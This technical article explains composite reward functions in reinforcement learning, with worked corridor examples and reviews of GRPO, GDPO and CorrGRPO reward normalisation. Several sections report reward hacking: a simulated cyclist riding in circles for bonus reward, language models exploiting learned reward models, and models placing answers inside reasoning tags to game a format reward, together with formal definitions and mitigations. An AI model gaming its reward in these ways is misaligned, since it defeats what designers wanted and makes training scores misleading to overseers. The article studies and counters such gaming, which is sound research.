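# Composite reward functions: a fixed task reward plus an adjustable shaping reward

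## The task reward, the shaping reward and the agent that learns from their sum

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Each time the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. In the simplest case, a single rule both produces every reward and defines success. In backgammon, for example, the agent might receive one point for winning and nothing otherwise.

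A composite reward function has two parts. The task reward, R, defines success and stays fixed. Someone outside the task adds the shaping reward, F, during training to guide the agent, and can change it without changing what success means. The agent learns from the sum, R + F, but its designers then judge it on R alone.

### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so the agent can choose well without remembering how it got there. In the setting that Laud (2004) describes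 in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent does not know what its actions do or what their effects are worth until it has tried them.

We can define the remaining terms using a two-step corridor with three states: A, B and the goal G. From A, the agent can only move to B, for a reward of 0. From B, it can step forward to G, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task), or step back to A, for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

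A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The corridor offers a real choice only at B, so a policy here amounts to a rule for what to do at B. The return is the sum of rewards along a course of action, with later rewards multiplied by powers of γ:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent that starts at A and goes straight to G gets a reward of 0 on its first step and 1 on its second, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that always turns back at B moves between A and B forever, and its return is 0. Other behaviour gives a return between these two values.

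| Behaviour at B | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|
| Always forward | 0.9 | 1 |
| Back once, then forward | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| Toss a fair coin each time (average) | 0.756 | 0.840 |
| Always back | 0 | 0 |

Because of the discount factor, each extra lap multiplies the return by 0.81. With γ = 1, an agent could make fifty laps before stepping into G and still get a return of 1, the same as an agent that walked straight there.

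The coin-tossing row contains averages because the behaviour involves chance. The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the average, or expected, return from state s onward. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, and picking the action with the largest optimal Q value in each state gives such a policy. In the corridor, the optimal Q values at B are 1 for stepping forward and 0.81 for stepping back. Stepping back has a value well above zero because the agent can still walk to G afterwards. A single wrong turn lowers the return by only 0.19, and the return falls to zero only if the agent keeps turning back forever.

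### One signal for training, another for judging

Laud calls R the "native" reward. The shaping function F assigns a second number to each transition, and the agent receives the sum of the two. Formally, this turns the native process M, with reward R, into a shaped process M′ with the same states, actions and transition probabilities but with reward R + F. Any ordinary learning algorithm can run on M′ as if it were a separate problem.

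This makes shaping easy to use, but an algorithm that receives only the sum cannot tell which part came from the task. If F rewards something that R does not, the agent learns to pursue that too. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this as training on M′ and evaluating on M. In the corridor, an agent that ends up walking straight from A to G scores 0.9 and one that ends up circling scores 0, regardless of how much shaping reward either received during training.

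R is called fixed because it defines success. Its designer could have written it differently, but scores from before and after a change to R don't measure the same thing. F affects only training, so a trainer can double it, halve it or drop it halfway through without changing the corridor's returns under R shown in the table. A fixed R can still be a poor stand-in for what people wanted, and adding F doesn't fix that.

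"Adjustable" likewise means only that someone can change F. Many designers write F before training and never change it. Bahrpeyma reserves the term "dynamic" for shaping whose rule a person or program revises after learning has begun. A bonus that differs from state to state is not dynamic for that reason alone, since its rule may never change.

### Why anyone adds F

Even when R defines success well, it can be nearly useless as a training signal on its own. Task rewards are often sparse, delayed or coarse, according to Bahrpeyma.

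A sparse reward is one that the agent rarely receives. A robot arm may be rewarded only after it reaches for, grasps and places an object, a sequence that random movement almost never completes. In the corridor, an agent that tosses a coin at B needs four steps on average to get from A to G. If the corridor were a hundred steps long, with the same coin toss at every state after the first, the average would be 10,000. Every reward is zero until the agent first reaches G, so until then it has nothing to learn from.

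Delay causes a different difficulty, the temporal credit assignment problem, which is to work out which of many earlier decisions deserve credit for a result. A backgammon player who is told only "won" or "lost" at the end has to judge every move from that one result. Laud and DeJong (2003) argue in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that the later a reward follows an action, the more decisions have come in between, and the weaker the evidence it gives about that action. The number of states the agent could have reached in the meantime grows exponentially with the delay, so a reliable estimate may need exponentially more samples.

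Even without any randomness, an algorithm can be slow to credit early actions for a later reward. A common family of algorithms, of which Q-learning is the best known, keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best current estimate at the next state. Suppose all estimates in the corridor start at zero and each update moves the estimate all the way to this target. On the first trip, the step from A to B changes nothing because the estimates at B are still zero. The step from B to G then sets the estimate for going forward at B to 1. The estimate for going forward at A rises to 0.9 only on the second trip. In the hundred-step corridor, the basic algorithm would need a hundred trips before any estimate at the first state rose above zero.

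A coarse reward is a single score for a long piece of behaviour, such as one mark for an entire written answer. It does not show which parts were good.

F can supply feedback when the task reward gives none. Laud argues that it also lets a designer give the agent prior knowledge. A person looking for a room in an unfamiliar building already knows what elevators do, where stairwells tend to be and how room numbers relate to floors. An agent whose state is a pair of coordinates knows none of this and must find the room by wandering. A designer can express such knowledge as small rewards, and because every reinforcement learner already accepts rewards, the learning algorithm doesn't need to change. Laud cites a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, which concluded that highly complex problems would force the field to give up learning from a blank slate. The argument is persuasive if the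 designer's knowledge is right and the rewards express it properly.

### Adding, replacing and redistributing

People use "reward shaping" loosely for almost any change to a reward. Bahrpeyma draws the distinction that matters here, separating the additive case from related methods by what each does to the reward R.

In the additive case, the agent's reward still includes the task reward R. Setting the shaping reward F to zero therefore recovers the original task, which provides a baseline for the shaped agent.

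Replacement removes R from training. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model then trains on the predicted scores. Often nobody has written down a task reward, and the learned reward can only be checked against something external, such as fresh human judgements or a held-out evaluator. The question of whether the learned reward "preserves the optimal policy of the original task" then has no definite meaning unless someone formally links that reward to the task.

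Redistribution keeps the total reward of an episode but changes when the agent receives it. Suppose an agent has walked from A to B to G and earned 1. After the episode, a redistribution scheme could credit 0.5 to each step, leaving the plain, undiscounted total at 1. An agent that circled earned a total of 0, so its redistributed rewards also sum to 0. A shaping reward of 0.5 for every step from A to B looks almost the same on the direct route, but it adds reward that R never contained, and it gives that reward to the circling agent too. Bahrpeyma puts relabelling in the same class as redistribution. In relabelling, the trainer rescores an episode as though the agent had been aiming for what it actually achieved, which generally changes the total.

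These boundaries are not standard across the field, and Bahrpeyma presents the classes as definitions for one review. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar distinction under other names, grouping shaping and auxiliary tasks as "reward composition" and rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences as "reward modeling". A reward's source does not determine its class, either. The score of a learned preference model is a shaping reward if the trainer adds it to a task reward, and a replacement if the agent trains on it alone.

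### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two colleagues taught a pigeon to swat a small wooden ball down a miniature bowling alley. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, Skinner had until then let his apparatus deliver rewards. This time people watched the bird and rewarded closer and closer approximations by hand. The term first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". A magazine reporter who doubted the article brought him a Dalmatian and asked him to make it run up a wall. Skinner put horizontal stripes on the wall and gave the dog meat for reaching one stripe, then only for reaching a higher one. Within twenty minutes the dog was running up the wall.

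Laud applies the idea of shaping to machines, using the example of an animal in a box with a lever that releases food. Waiting for the animal to press the lever by accident is slow, so the trainer also feeds it for approaching. The food from the lever corresponds to R and the trainer's extra food to F. Skinner also kept raising the standard, so he stopped rewarding earlier approximations. This part of his method is easily lost when it is applied to machines. If a designer writes F once and leaves it unchanged, it keeps rewarding the early steps throughout training.

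Robotics researchers took up shaping in the 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) trained simulated and real robots, and got the best results when both the robot's control architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behaviour. In the same year, Matarić used successive levels of shaping on a robot foraging task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist extra reward for riding towards a goal, and at one point the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus repeatedly. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved the central theorem for the additive form, which is that one kind of F, built from differences in a number assigned to each state, leaves the best policies unchanged.

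The circling cyclist and the theorem both concern whether F changes the task, that is, whether the best behaviour under R + F is still the best under R. Bahrpeyma judges that theory answers this well under stated conditions but offers much less on when the shaped task is easier to learn. Even if F leaves the task unchanged, it may alter how quickly the agent learns, what it tries first, and which of several equally good solutions it settles on.

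It also matters who controls F, whether that party wants the task done, and whether the agent's own behaviour can affect the later values of F. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what a learner finds out by interacting with its environment from what an outside source supplies. A person can learn to avoid certain berries from the environment, by eating them and falling ill, or from an outside source, such as a friend's warning. The cyclist's designers were an outside source, and they wanted the agent to reach the goal. Other outside sources include a person watching the training or another program.

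## How the two rewards are combined

The simplest way to combine the two rewards is to add the shaping reward F to the task reward R. Designers can also give F only when the agent succeeds, multiply it by a weight that changes during training, or use it only to choose between policies that do equally well on the task. All of these methods can fail even when whoever supplies F wants the task done.

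### Adding with a weight

Most designers multiply F by a weight before adding it:

training reward = R + wF

Suppose F is 1 for every step from A to B, to encourage the corridor agent to set off. An agent that walks straight to G then has a return of w + 0.9. An agent that circles forever collects w on every second step, for a return of w/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26w. With w = 0.1, walking straight returns 1.0 and circling returns 0.53. With w = 0.3, walking straight returns 1.2 and circling returns 1.58, so the best policy never reaches G, even though 0.3 is small compared with the task reward of 1. Circling becomes the better policy when w exceeds about 0.21.

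In larger problems, F is itself a weighted sum of several terms, and good weights are hard to guess. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, trained agents on such sums and judged them by a separate task score that the agents never received. They used a search program to choose the weights, the learning algorithm's settings (such as its learning rate), or both. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk as far as possible. With one of the two algorithms they tried, the default configuration scored 3,273, tuning only the weights raised this to 5,284, tuning only the settings to 4,881, and tuning both to 6,033. In a moon-landing simulation, the best weight on distance from the landing pad shifted strongly as the settings changed, so a weight that works for one learner may fail for another on the same task.

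In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. At each time step the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding it at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.0 once the bricks were stacked. With the stacking reward alone, the arm learned nothing. Adding a grasping reward taught it to grasp, but slowly. A further reward for approaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still learned nothing beyond grasping. The arm learned the whole task only when the reward also rose smoothly as it carried the first brick towards the second.

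The researchers saw several failures while designing these rewards. One agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another flipped the brick over because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. A third held the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Stacking was still much better under the published values, since with 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 and stacking it within ten steps earns about 90. But the agent had to give up 0.25 per step and earn nothing for a while to discover this, so a summed reward can make the intended policy the best one and still keep the agent from finding it.

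Popov and colleagues also trained an agent without F. They started each episode somewhere along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the agent often began close to success. It learned to stack from the stacking reward alone within a million time steps.

### Paying the bonus only for success

A gate withholds the shaping reward until the task reward for the episode reaches some threshold t:

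training reward = R + wF if R ≥ t, and R alone otherwise

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends a gate when F is much easier to earn than R. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to reward a language model for writing fast code only if the code passes every test. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses gates in a checklist for scoring generated images. If an image fails one question, it scores zero on every question that depends on it, so an image with no dog earns no credit for the dog's colour.

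With a gate, an agent that circles forever in the corridor earns nothing. But the gate also removes F from every failed episode, which is where a sparse task reward most needs supplementing. A gated bonus would not help a coin-tossing agent reach G for the first time in the hundred-step corridor. Gating suits an agent that already succeeds sometimes and needs to succeed in a better way.

A gate does not limit how much F the agent can collect, either. With w = 0.5, an agent that makes one lap before stepping into G passes the gate with two bonuses and gets a return of 1.63 instead of 1.4. Rewards for speed or brevity avoid this problem if each answer can earn them only once.

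### A price that rises when the agent breaks a rule

Sometimes a designer knows how much of something is enough, but not what weight would produce it. The problem is then to make the return under R as high as possible while keeping the return under a second reward, C, at or above some level d. The trainer gives the agent R + λC and adjusts λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − J))

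Here J is the agent's current expected return under C, and η is a small step size. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises when J is below d and falls when J is above it, though never below zero. The shaping reward is λC, so its weight changes during training by a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues mention a related 2023 method for language models, Safe RLHF, which judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately and adjusts the balance between them during training.

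This rule can make the agent alternate between two extreme policies. Suppose the designer wants the corridor agent to go back and check on A occasionally. C is 1 for each step back from B, and its return J, counted from B, should be at least 0.5. Stepping forward at B is worth 1, and stepping back every time is worth λ/0.19. When λ is below 0.19, the best policy is to always step forward, so the agent never checks on A and J is 0. When λ is above 0.19, the best policy is to always step back, so J is 5.26 and the agent never reaches G.

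The designer wants a policy in between, such as stepping back about 36% of the time, which gives a J of exactly 0.5. This policy ties with all the others when the shaping weight is exactly 0.19, but no weight makes it better than all of them. An agent that keeps moving to the current best policy will therefore alternate between never checking and never leaving. Its average over many rounds may satisfy the rule even though its final policy does not.

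### Strict priority

Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, compares policies on R first and looks at F only to break ties. Policy π beats policy π′ if

J_R(π) > J_R(π′), or J_R(π) = J_R(π′) and J_F(π) > J_F(π′)

where J_R and J_F are the expected returns under each reward. In the corridor, only the policy of always stepping forward has a task return of 0.9 from A, so no amount of F can make circling the better choice. Some researchers propose the same ordering for agents that must accept correction before pursuing anything else.

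Exact ties are rare, however. A learner works from noisy estimates, so two equally good policies may seem to have task returns of 0.900 and 0.899, and the learner then chooses between them based on noise instead of F. Designers can set a tolerance and treat any policy within it of the best as tied. With a tolerance of 0.2, a corridor agent could make one lap before finishing, which lowers its task return from 0.9 to 0.729, but not two. Like the weight in a weighted sum, the tolerance sets how much R the designer will give up for F.

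### Stated weights and effective weights

A learning algorithm changes a policy only when some behaviours receive more reward than others. For example, if every answer a language model writes receives the reward for correct formatting, that reward has no influence, whatever its weight. Otherwise, its influence depends on its weight and how much it varies between answers.

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools using two equally weighted rewards. The format reward was 0 or 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, so correctness could change the total by six times as much. Rewards also add up when earning one requires earning others. Hu and colleagues give code 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing all tests. A program can't pass the tests without earning the other three rewards, so these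 terms give a passing program 0.95 more than one with a syntax error.

Language-model training adds another complication, because the most common method rescales the rewards. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update and usually adds a penalty for departing from a reference model. Because the group's mean reward serves as the baseline, the trainer does not need a second model to estimate one.

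When there are several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and apply the advantage formula to the total. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, so the advantages are still −0.707 and +0.707. Training therefore reinforces the second answer equally whether it earns one reward or both.

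### What DeepSeek added to accuracy

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek used GRPO to train language models to reason, with 16 answers to each question. The reward for its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. A program awarded the accuracy reward by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running code against test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit them during large-scale training.

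The resulting model reasoned well but mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward when training DeepSeek-R1, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This term lowered performance, which the paper describes only as a slight degradation. In a test on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics results stayed comparable and coding results became slightly worse. DeepSeek kept the term because people found the output easier to read, which the accuracy reward did not measure.

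The formula for the advantage implies that the size of this term varied from question to question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and two correct answers to the same question are 100% and 98% in the target language. Their totals differ by 0.02, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +0.707 and −0.707, the same as if one were right and the other wrong. On questions that the model always gets right, small differences in language can supply the whole training signal.

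### Normalising each reward separately

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a change to GRPO called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It applies the advantage formula to each reward separately, multiplies each result by that reward's weight, and adds them. It then rescales the sums across the training batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Before this rescaling, the two-answer case with totals of 0 and 1 still gives ±0.707, but the case with totals of 0 and 2 gives ±1.414 because both rewards contribute.

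Separate normalisation does not recover every lost distinction. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Each reward produces a signal when normalised separately, but the two signals are exact opposites, so they cancel at equal weights.

Dividing each reward by its own spread also changes its effective weight. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and can earn 1 for a correct answer and 1 for a short one. Eight answers are correct. One of those eight is too long, and the other 15 answers are short. The last column shows the results when only correct answers can earn the length reward. The figures leave out GDPO's final rescaling, which does not change their order.

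| Answers | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, gated length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 correct and short | +1.10 | +1.22 | +2.07 |
| 1 correct but long | −0.85 | −2.78 | +0.11 |
| 8 wrong but short | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.82 |

GRPO treats the long correct answer and the short wrong ones alike. GDPO penalizes the long correct answer almost four times as heavily as the wrong ones, because few answers in this group fail on length, so a failing score is far from the mean relative to the spread. Length therefore matters far more than correctness in this group, even though the designer weighted the two rewards equally. The gate reverses the order, ranking the wrong answers below the long correct one.

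### Correctness against length

Liu and colleagues tested this pair of rewards on three models: Qwen3-4B-Instruct and two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model trained for 500 steps on competition mathematics, writing 16 answers per problem. An answer earned 1 for being correct and 1 for being at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) long.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Training made answers far shorter but lowered accuracy on AIME, a difficult American school competition. The 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 29.8% to 23.1% with GRPO and to 29.4% with GDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and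 to 56.9% with GDPO.

The 7-billion-parameter model also trained with the gated length reward. Its AIME results were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy under both methods but also led to more long answers, as the 16-answer example would suggest. Only GDPO with the gate beat the untrained model.

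Changing the weight had much less effect. With the plain length reward, the researchers kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Once they gated the length reward, lowering its weight steadily relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model will optimize a much easier reward first, and that moderate changes in weight have little effect on this, so a designer who cares which reward comes first should build that order into the reward itself.

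The evidence for the gate is stronger than the evidence for GDPO. AIME has 30 problems, so the 4.4-point difference between the last two rows is little more than one problem. On easier tests the two methods were often close, and with the plain length reward GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on some of them, including the MATH benchmark for the 7-billion-parameter model. The tool-calling results are less noisy because they average five training runs. In those results, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

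### Later evidence on separate normalisation

Several papers support normalising rewards separately. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that GRPO's signal depends only on the total reward, so answers with the same total get the same signal however they earned it. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, using one reward for agreement among a model's own answers and another for its confidence. When they added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward had roughly ten times as much influence on the training updates as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Separate normalisation helped, but training still broke down at around step 240 until they added another safeguard.

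Ban and colleagues similarly found that in image generation, the reward with the largest variance dominates a plain weighted sum. Using GDPO, they trained an image model on two rewards, one for following the prompt and one for visual appeal. The prompt-following score rose by 10.5% and the visual-appeal score by 3.5%. Training on either reward alone had lowered the other score.

Hu and colleagues dispute this remedy. They keep GRPO's weighted total, which preserves the designer's stated weights, and change only the divisor. GRPO's divisor grows with the variance of each reward, so one reward on a large scale can dominate it. In their example with four answers, a single reward accounts for 91% of the total's variance. Their method, CorrGRPO, instead computes the divisor from correlations, which do not depend on scale.

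CorrGRPO's inventors compared it with GRPO and GDPO on coding tasks with seven rewards. Averaged over four benchmarks, GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and 1.6 points ahead at 7 billion. CorrGRPO beat GDPO at every size, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. The inventors did not include GDPO in their experiments on other tasks.

The result also casts doubt on the usual explanation for GDPO's gains. In the two-answer case, CorrGRPO gives ±0.5 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, so it loses the same distinction as GRPO, yet it did better. Liu and colleagues had also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which does separate the two cases, but that model's rate of correct formatting on the tool-calling task was 0%. Separating the two cases is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, and how each method sets the relative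 strength of the rewards may matter more.

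## When an added reward changes the task

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward whenever it rode closer to the goal and no penalty when it rode away. It learned to ride in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, around its starting point. It was rewarded on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and was not penalised on the rest. The learning algorithm was working correctly, since circling scored well under the reward it was given.

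In slides presenting *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Toryn Klassen illustrates the fault with a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward therefore gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, the agent can collect more than the goal's 100 by repeating the trip often enough.

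Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, and they reproduced it on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in one corner and received a reward for reaching the opposite one. In one version, it also received a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, the two directions that lead to the goal. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, this agent got worse with training because it found a cycle and stopped pursuing the goal. With the discount factor of 0.99, an agent on the square next to the goal earns a discounted total of about 49.7 by stepping away and back forever. The goal reward would have to be almost 49 times the bonus for finishing to be the better choice.

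In a task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the same researchers added a bonus for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This did less damage, because the aim is to keep going for as long as possible and repeating a cycle can achieve that. But an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would never earn the bonus, so one of the best policies for the task was no longer among the best for the combined reward.

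### How large a bonus the corridor can bear

In the two-step corridor, endless circling beats the direct route once the bonus b for each move from A to B exceeds about 0.211. That figure depends on the discount factor. For any γ, the direct route is worth b + γ and circling is worth b/(1 − γ²), so the threshold is

b = (1 − γ²)/γ

The smallest bonus that can make the agent cycle instead of reaching the goal falls to 0.020 with γ = 0.99 and to 0.002 with γ = 0.999. It shrinks because a higher γ gives more weight to distant rewards, and an agent that cycles keeps collecting the bonus forever, while it receives the goal reward only once.

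The best policy changes abruptly at the threshold. At b = 0.21 it walks straight to G and has a task return of 0.9, but at b = 0.22 it circles and has a task return of 0. Switching from walking straight to circling at b = 0.22 raises an agent's training return from 1.12 to 1.16, so anyone watching only the training return would think the agent had improved.

Penalizing the agent for retreating, as well as rewarding it for advancing, can stop it from gaining reward by moving back and forth. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* traces some well-known shaping faults to bonuses that lack the necessary offsetting penalties.

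### A general bound, and why it is weak

One might hope that a small enough F is always safe. There is a bound of this kind. Suppose F never exceeds ε in size on any step. Then adding F changes the return of any policy by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let π\* be the best policy under R and π′ the best under R + F. Adding F can lower the score of π\* by at most ε/(1 − γ) and raise the score of π′ by at most the same amount. Since π′ scores at least as well as π\* once F is included, its lead under R + F can hide a task loss of at most the two changes combined:

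J_R(π\*) − J_R(π′) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

In the corridor, 1 − γ is 0.1, so the bound is 20ε. The agent cannot lose more than 0.9, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.045. The bonus does not become harmful until 0.211, almost five times higher. Between these values, the best policy still takes the agent straight to G, even though the bound allows for a total loss.

The gap arises because the bound allows for the worst possible F, which at every step lowers the good policy's reward by ε and raises the bad policy's by ε. In the corridor, however, the bonus is never negative, and the agent collects it once on the direct route and only on every second step when circling. Knowing only that F is never negative halves the bound to 10ε, which is informative for ε below 0.09.

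Without such knowledge, no tighter bound is possible. For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The first button gives a task reward of 0.19, from which F subtracts 0.1. The second gives no task reward, but F adds 0.1. The agent always presses the second button because its combined reward is 0.10, compared with 0.09 for the first. It loses 0.19 in task reward per step, for a discounted total of 1.9, close to the bound of 2.

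The bound is nearly useless for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 it is 200ε, so in a corridor with a goal worth 1, any bonus above 0.005 makes the bound larger than the value of the goal and therefore uninformative.

### A definition of reward hacking

The bound concerns only the best policy under each reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, defined reward hacking in terms of every pair of policies. Take a reward used for training, with expected return J₁, and a true reward, with expected return J₂. The training reward is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

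J₁(π′) > J₁(π) and J₂(π′) < J₂(π)

An agent could move from π to π′ and score better in training while doing worse at what people wanted. Walking straight and circling are such a pair in the corridor when b = 0.22. Hackability is a property of the two rewards and the available policies, so it does not mean that a particular agent will make the move.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if the available policies include all stochastic ones (policies that may choose actions at random, with any probabilities), two rewards rule out hacking only if one of them gives every policy the same expected return or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. If two rewards weight these frequencies differently enough that neither exception applies, some small adjustment to a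 policy that mixes its actions raises one return and lowers the other.

The corridor cannot show this because its policies differ in only one choice. Suppose the agent can also wait at A for a reward of 0, and that b is 0.1, well below the threshold.

| Behaviour | Task return | Return with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Leaves A with probability 5% at each step, then goes straight to G | 0.31 | 0.34 |
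| Circles forever | 0 | 0.53 |

Walking straight is still the best policy under both rewards, so a perfect learner would still choose it. But the hesitant agent in the second row would raise its training return by switching to circling, which would reduce its task return to zero. The ranking of mediocre policies matters too, because real learners improve in small steps from poor starting points and often don't reach the best policy.

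If R and R + F both distinguish between policies, the theorem implies that F rules out hacking only if F's own expected return is the same for every policy or equals a multiple of the task return plus a constant. Any other F, however small, reverses the order of some pair of policies. This holds whether an engineer writes F, a language model generates it, or it comes from users' ratings, as part of F did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in 2025.

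The theorem is a limited warning because it does not establish how much the task return falls or whether training ever reaches the pair. It also requires a continuous range of policies. If an agent must choose from a finite list, two rewards can rank the list differently without reversing any pair.

### Penalties for known exploits

When an agent exploits its reward, designers often respond by adding a penalty for the exploit. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried this with language models answering multiple-choice medical questions. The prompt told the model to reason inside one pair of tags and give its answer inside another. Earlier work had found that models trained on a reward for correct answers sometimes stated the answer inside the reasoning tags without any reasoning, or put their reasoning outside the tags altogether.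 The new reward was

total = 1.0 × answer reward − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer reward was 1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format, although cheating would be most advantageous in that case.

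To compute the early-answer penalty, a program turned the text inside the reasoning tags into a vector and compared it with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity score exceeded a threshold, that score became the penalty. The structure penalty was a fixed amount for writing too many words before the opening reasoning tag.

The researchers trained two models of about 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 questions from a medical licensing dataset. They tested each model on 200 other questions from that dataset and 200 health questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. "Hacking" in the table is the share of responses that triggered either detector.

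| Model | Accuracy, same dataset | Hacking, same dataset | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro | Hacking, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, fine-tuned without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen, original | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen, fine-tuned without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

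The penalties clearly helped Qwen on both tests. The original Qwen scored well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that much of its trouble was with the format. For Llama, the penalties roughly halved the hacking rate on the familiar dataset, but the original model hacked even less. On MMLU-Pro, the penalized Llama had the highest hacking rate and the lowest accuracy of the three versions, though the rise from 32% to 36% is only eight responses out of 200.

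Fifteen people also compared responses from the penalized Llama and the original, and preferred the penalized model's more than five times as often. Because the original had received no fine-tuning, this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the rest of the training. Two language model judges gave the penalized model hacking scores that didn't correlate with each other, so the scores offer little independent support.

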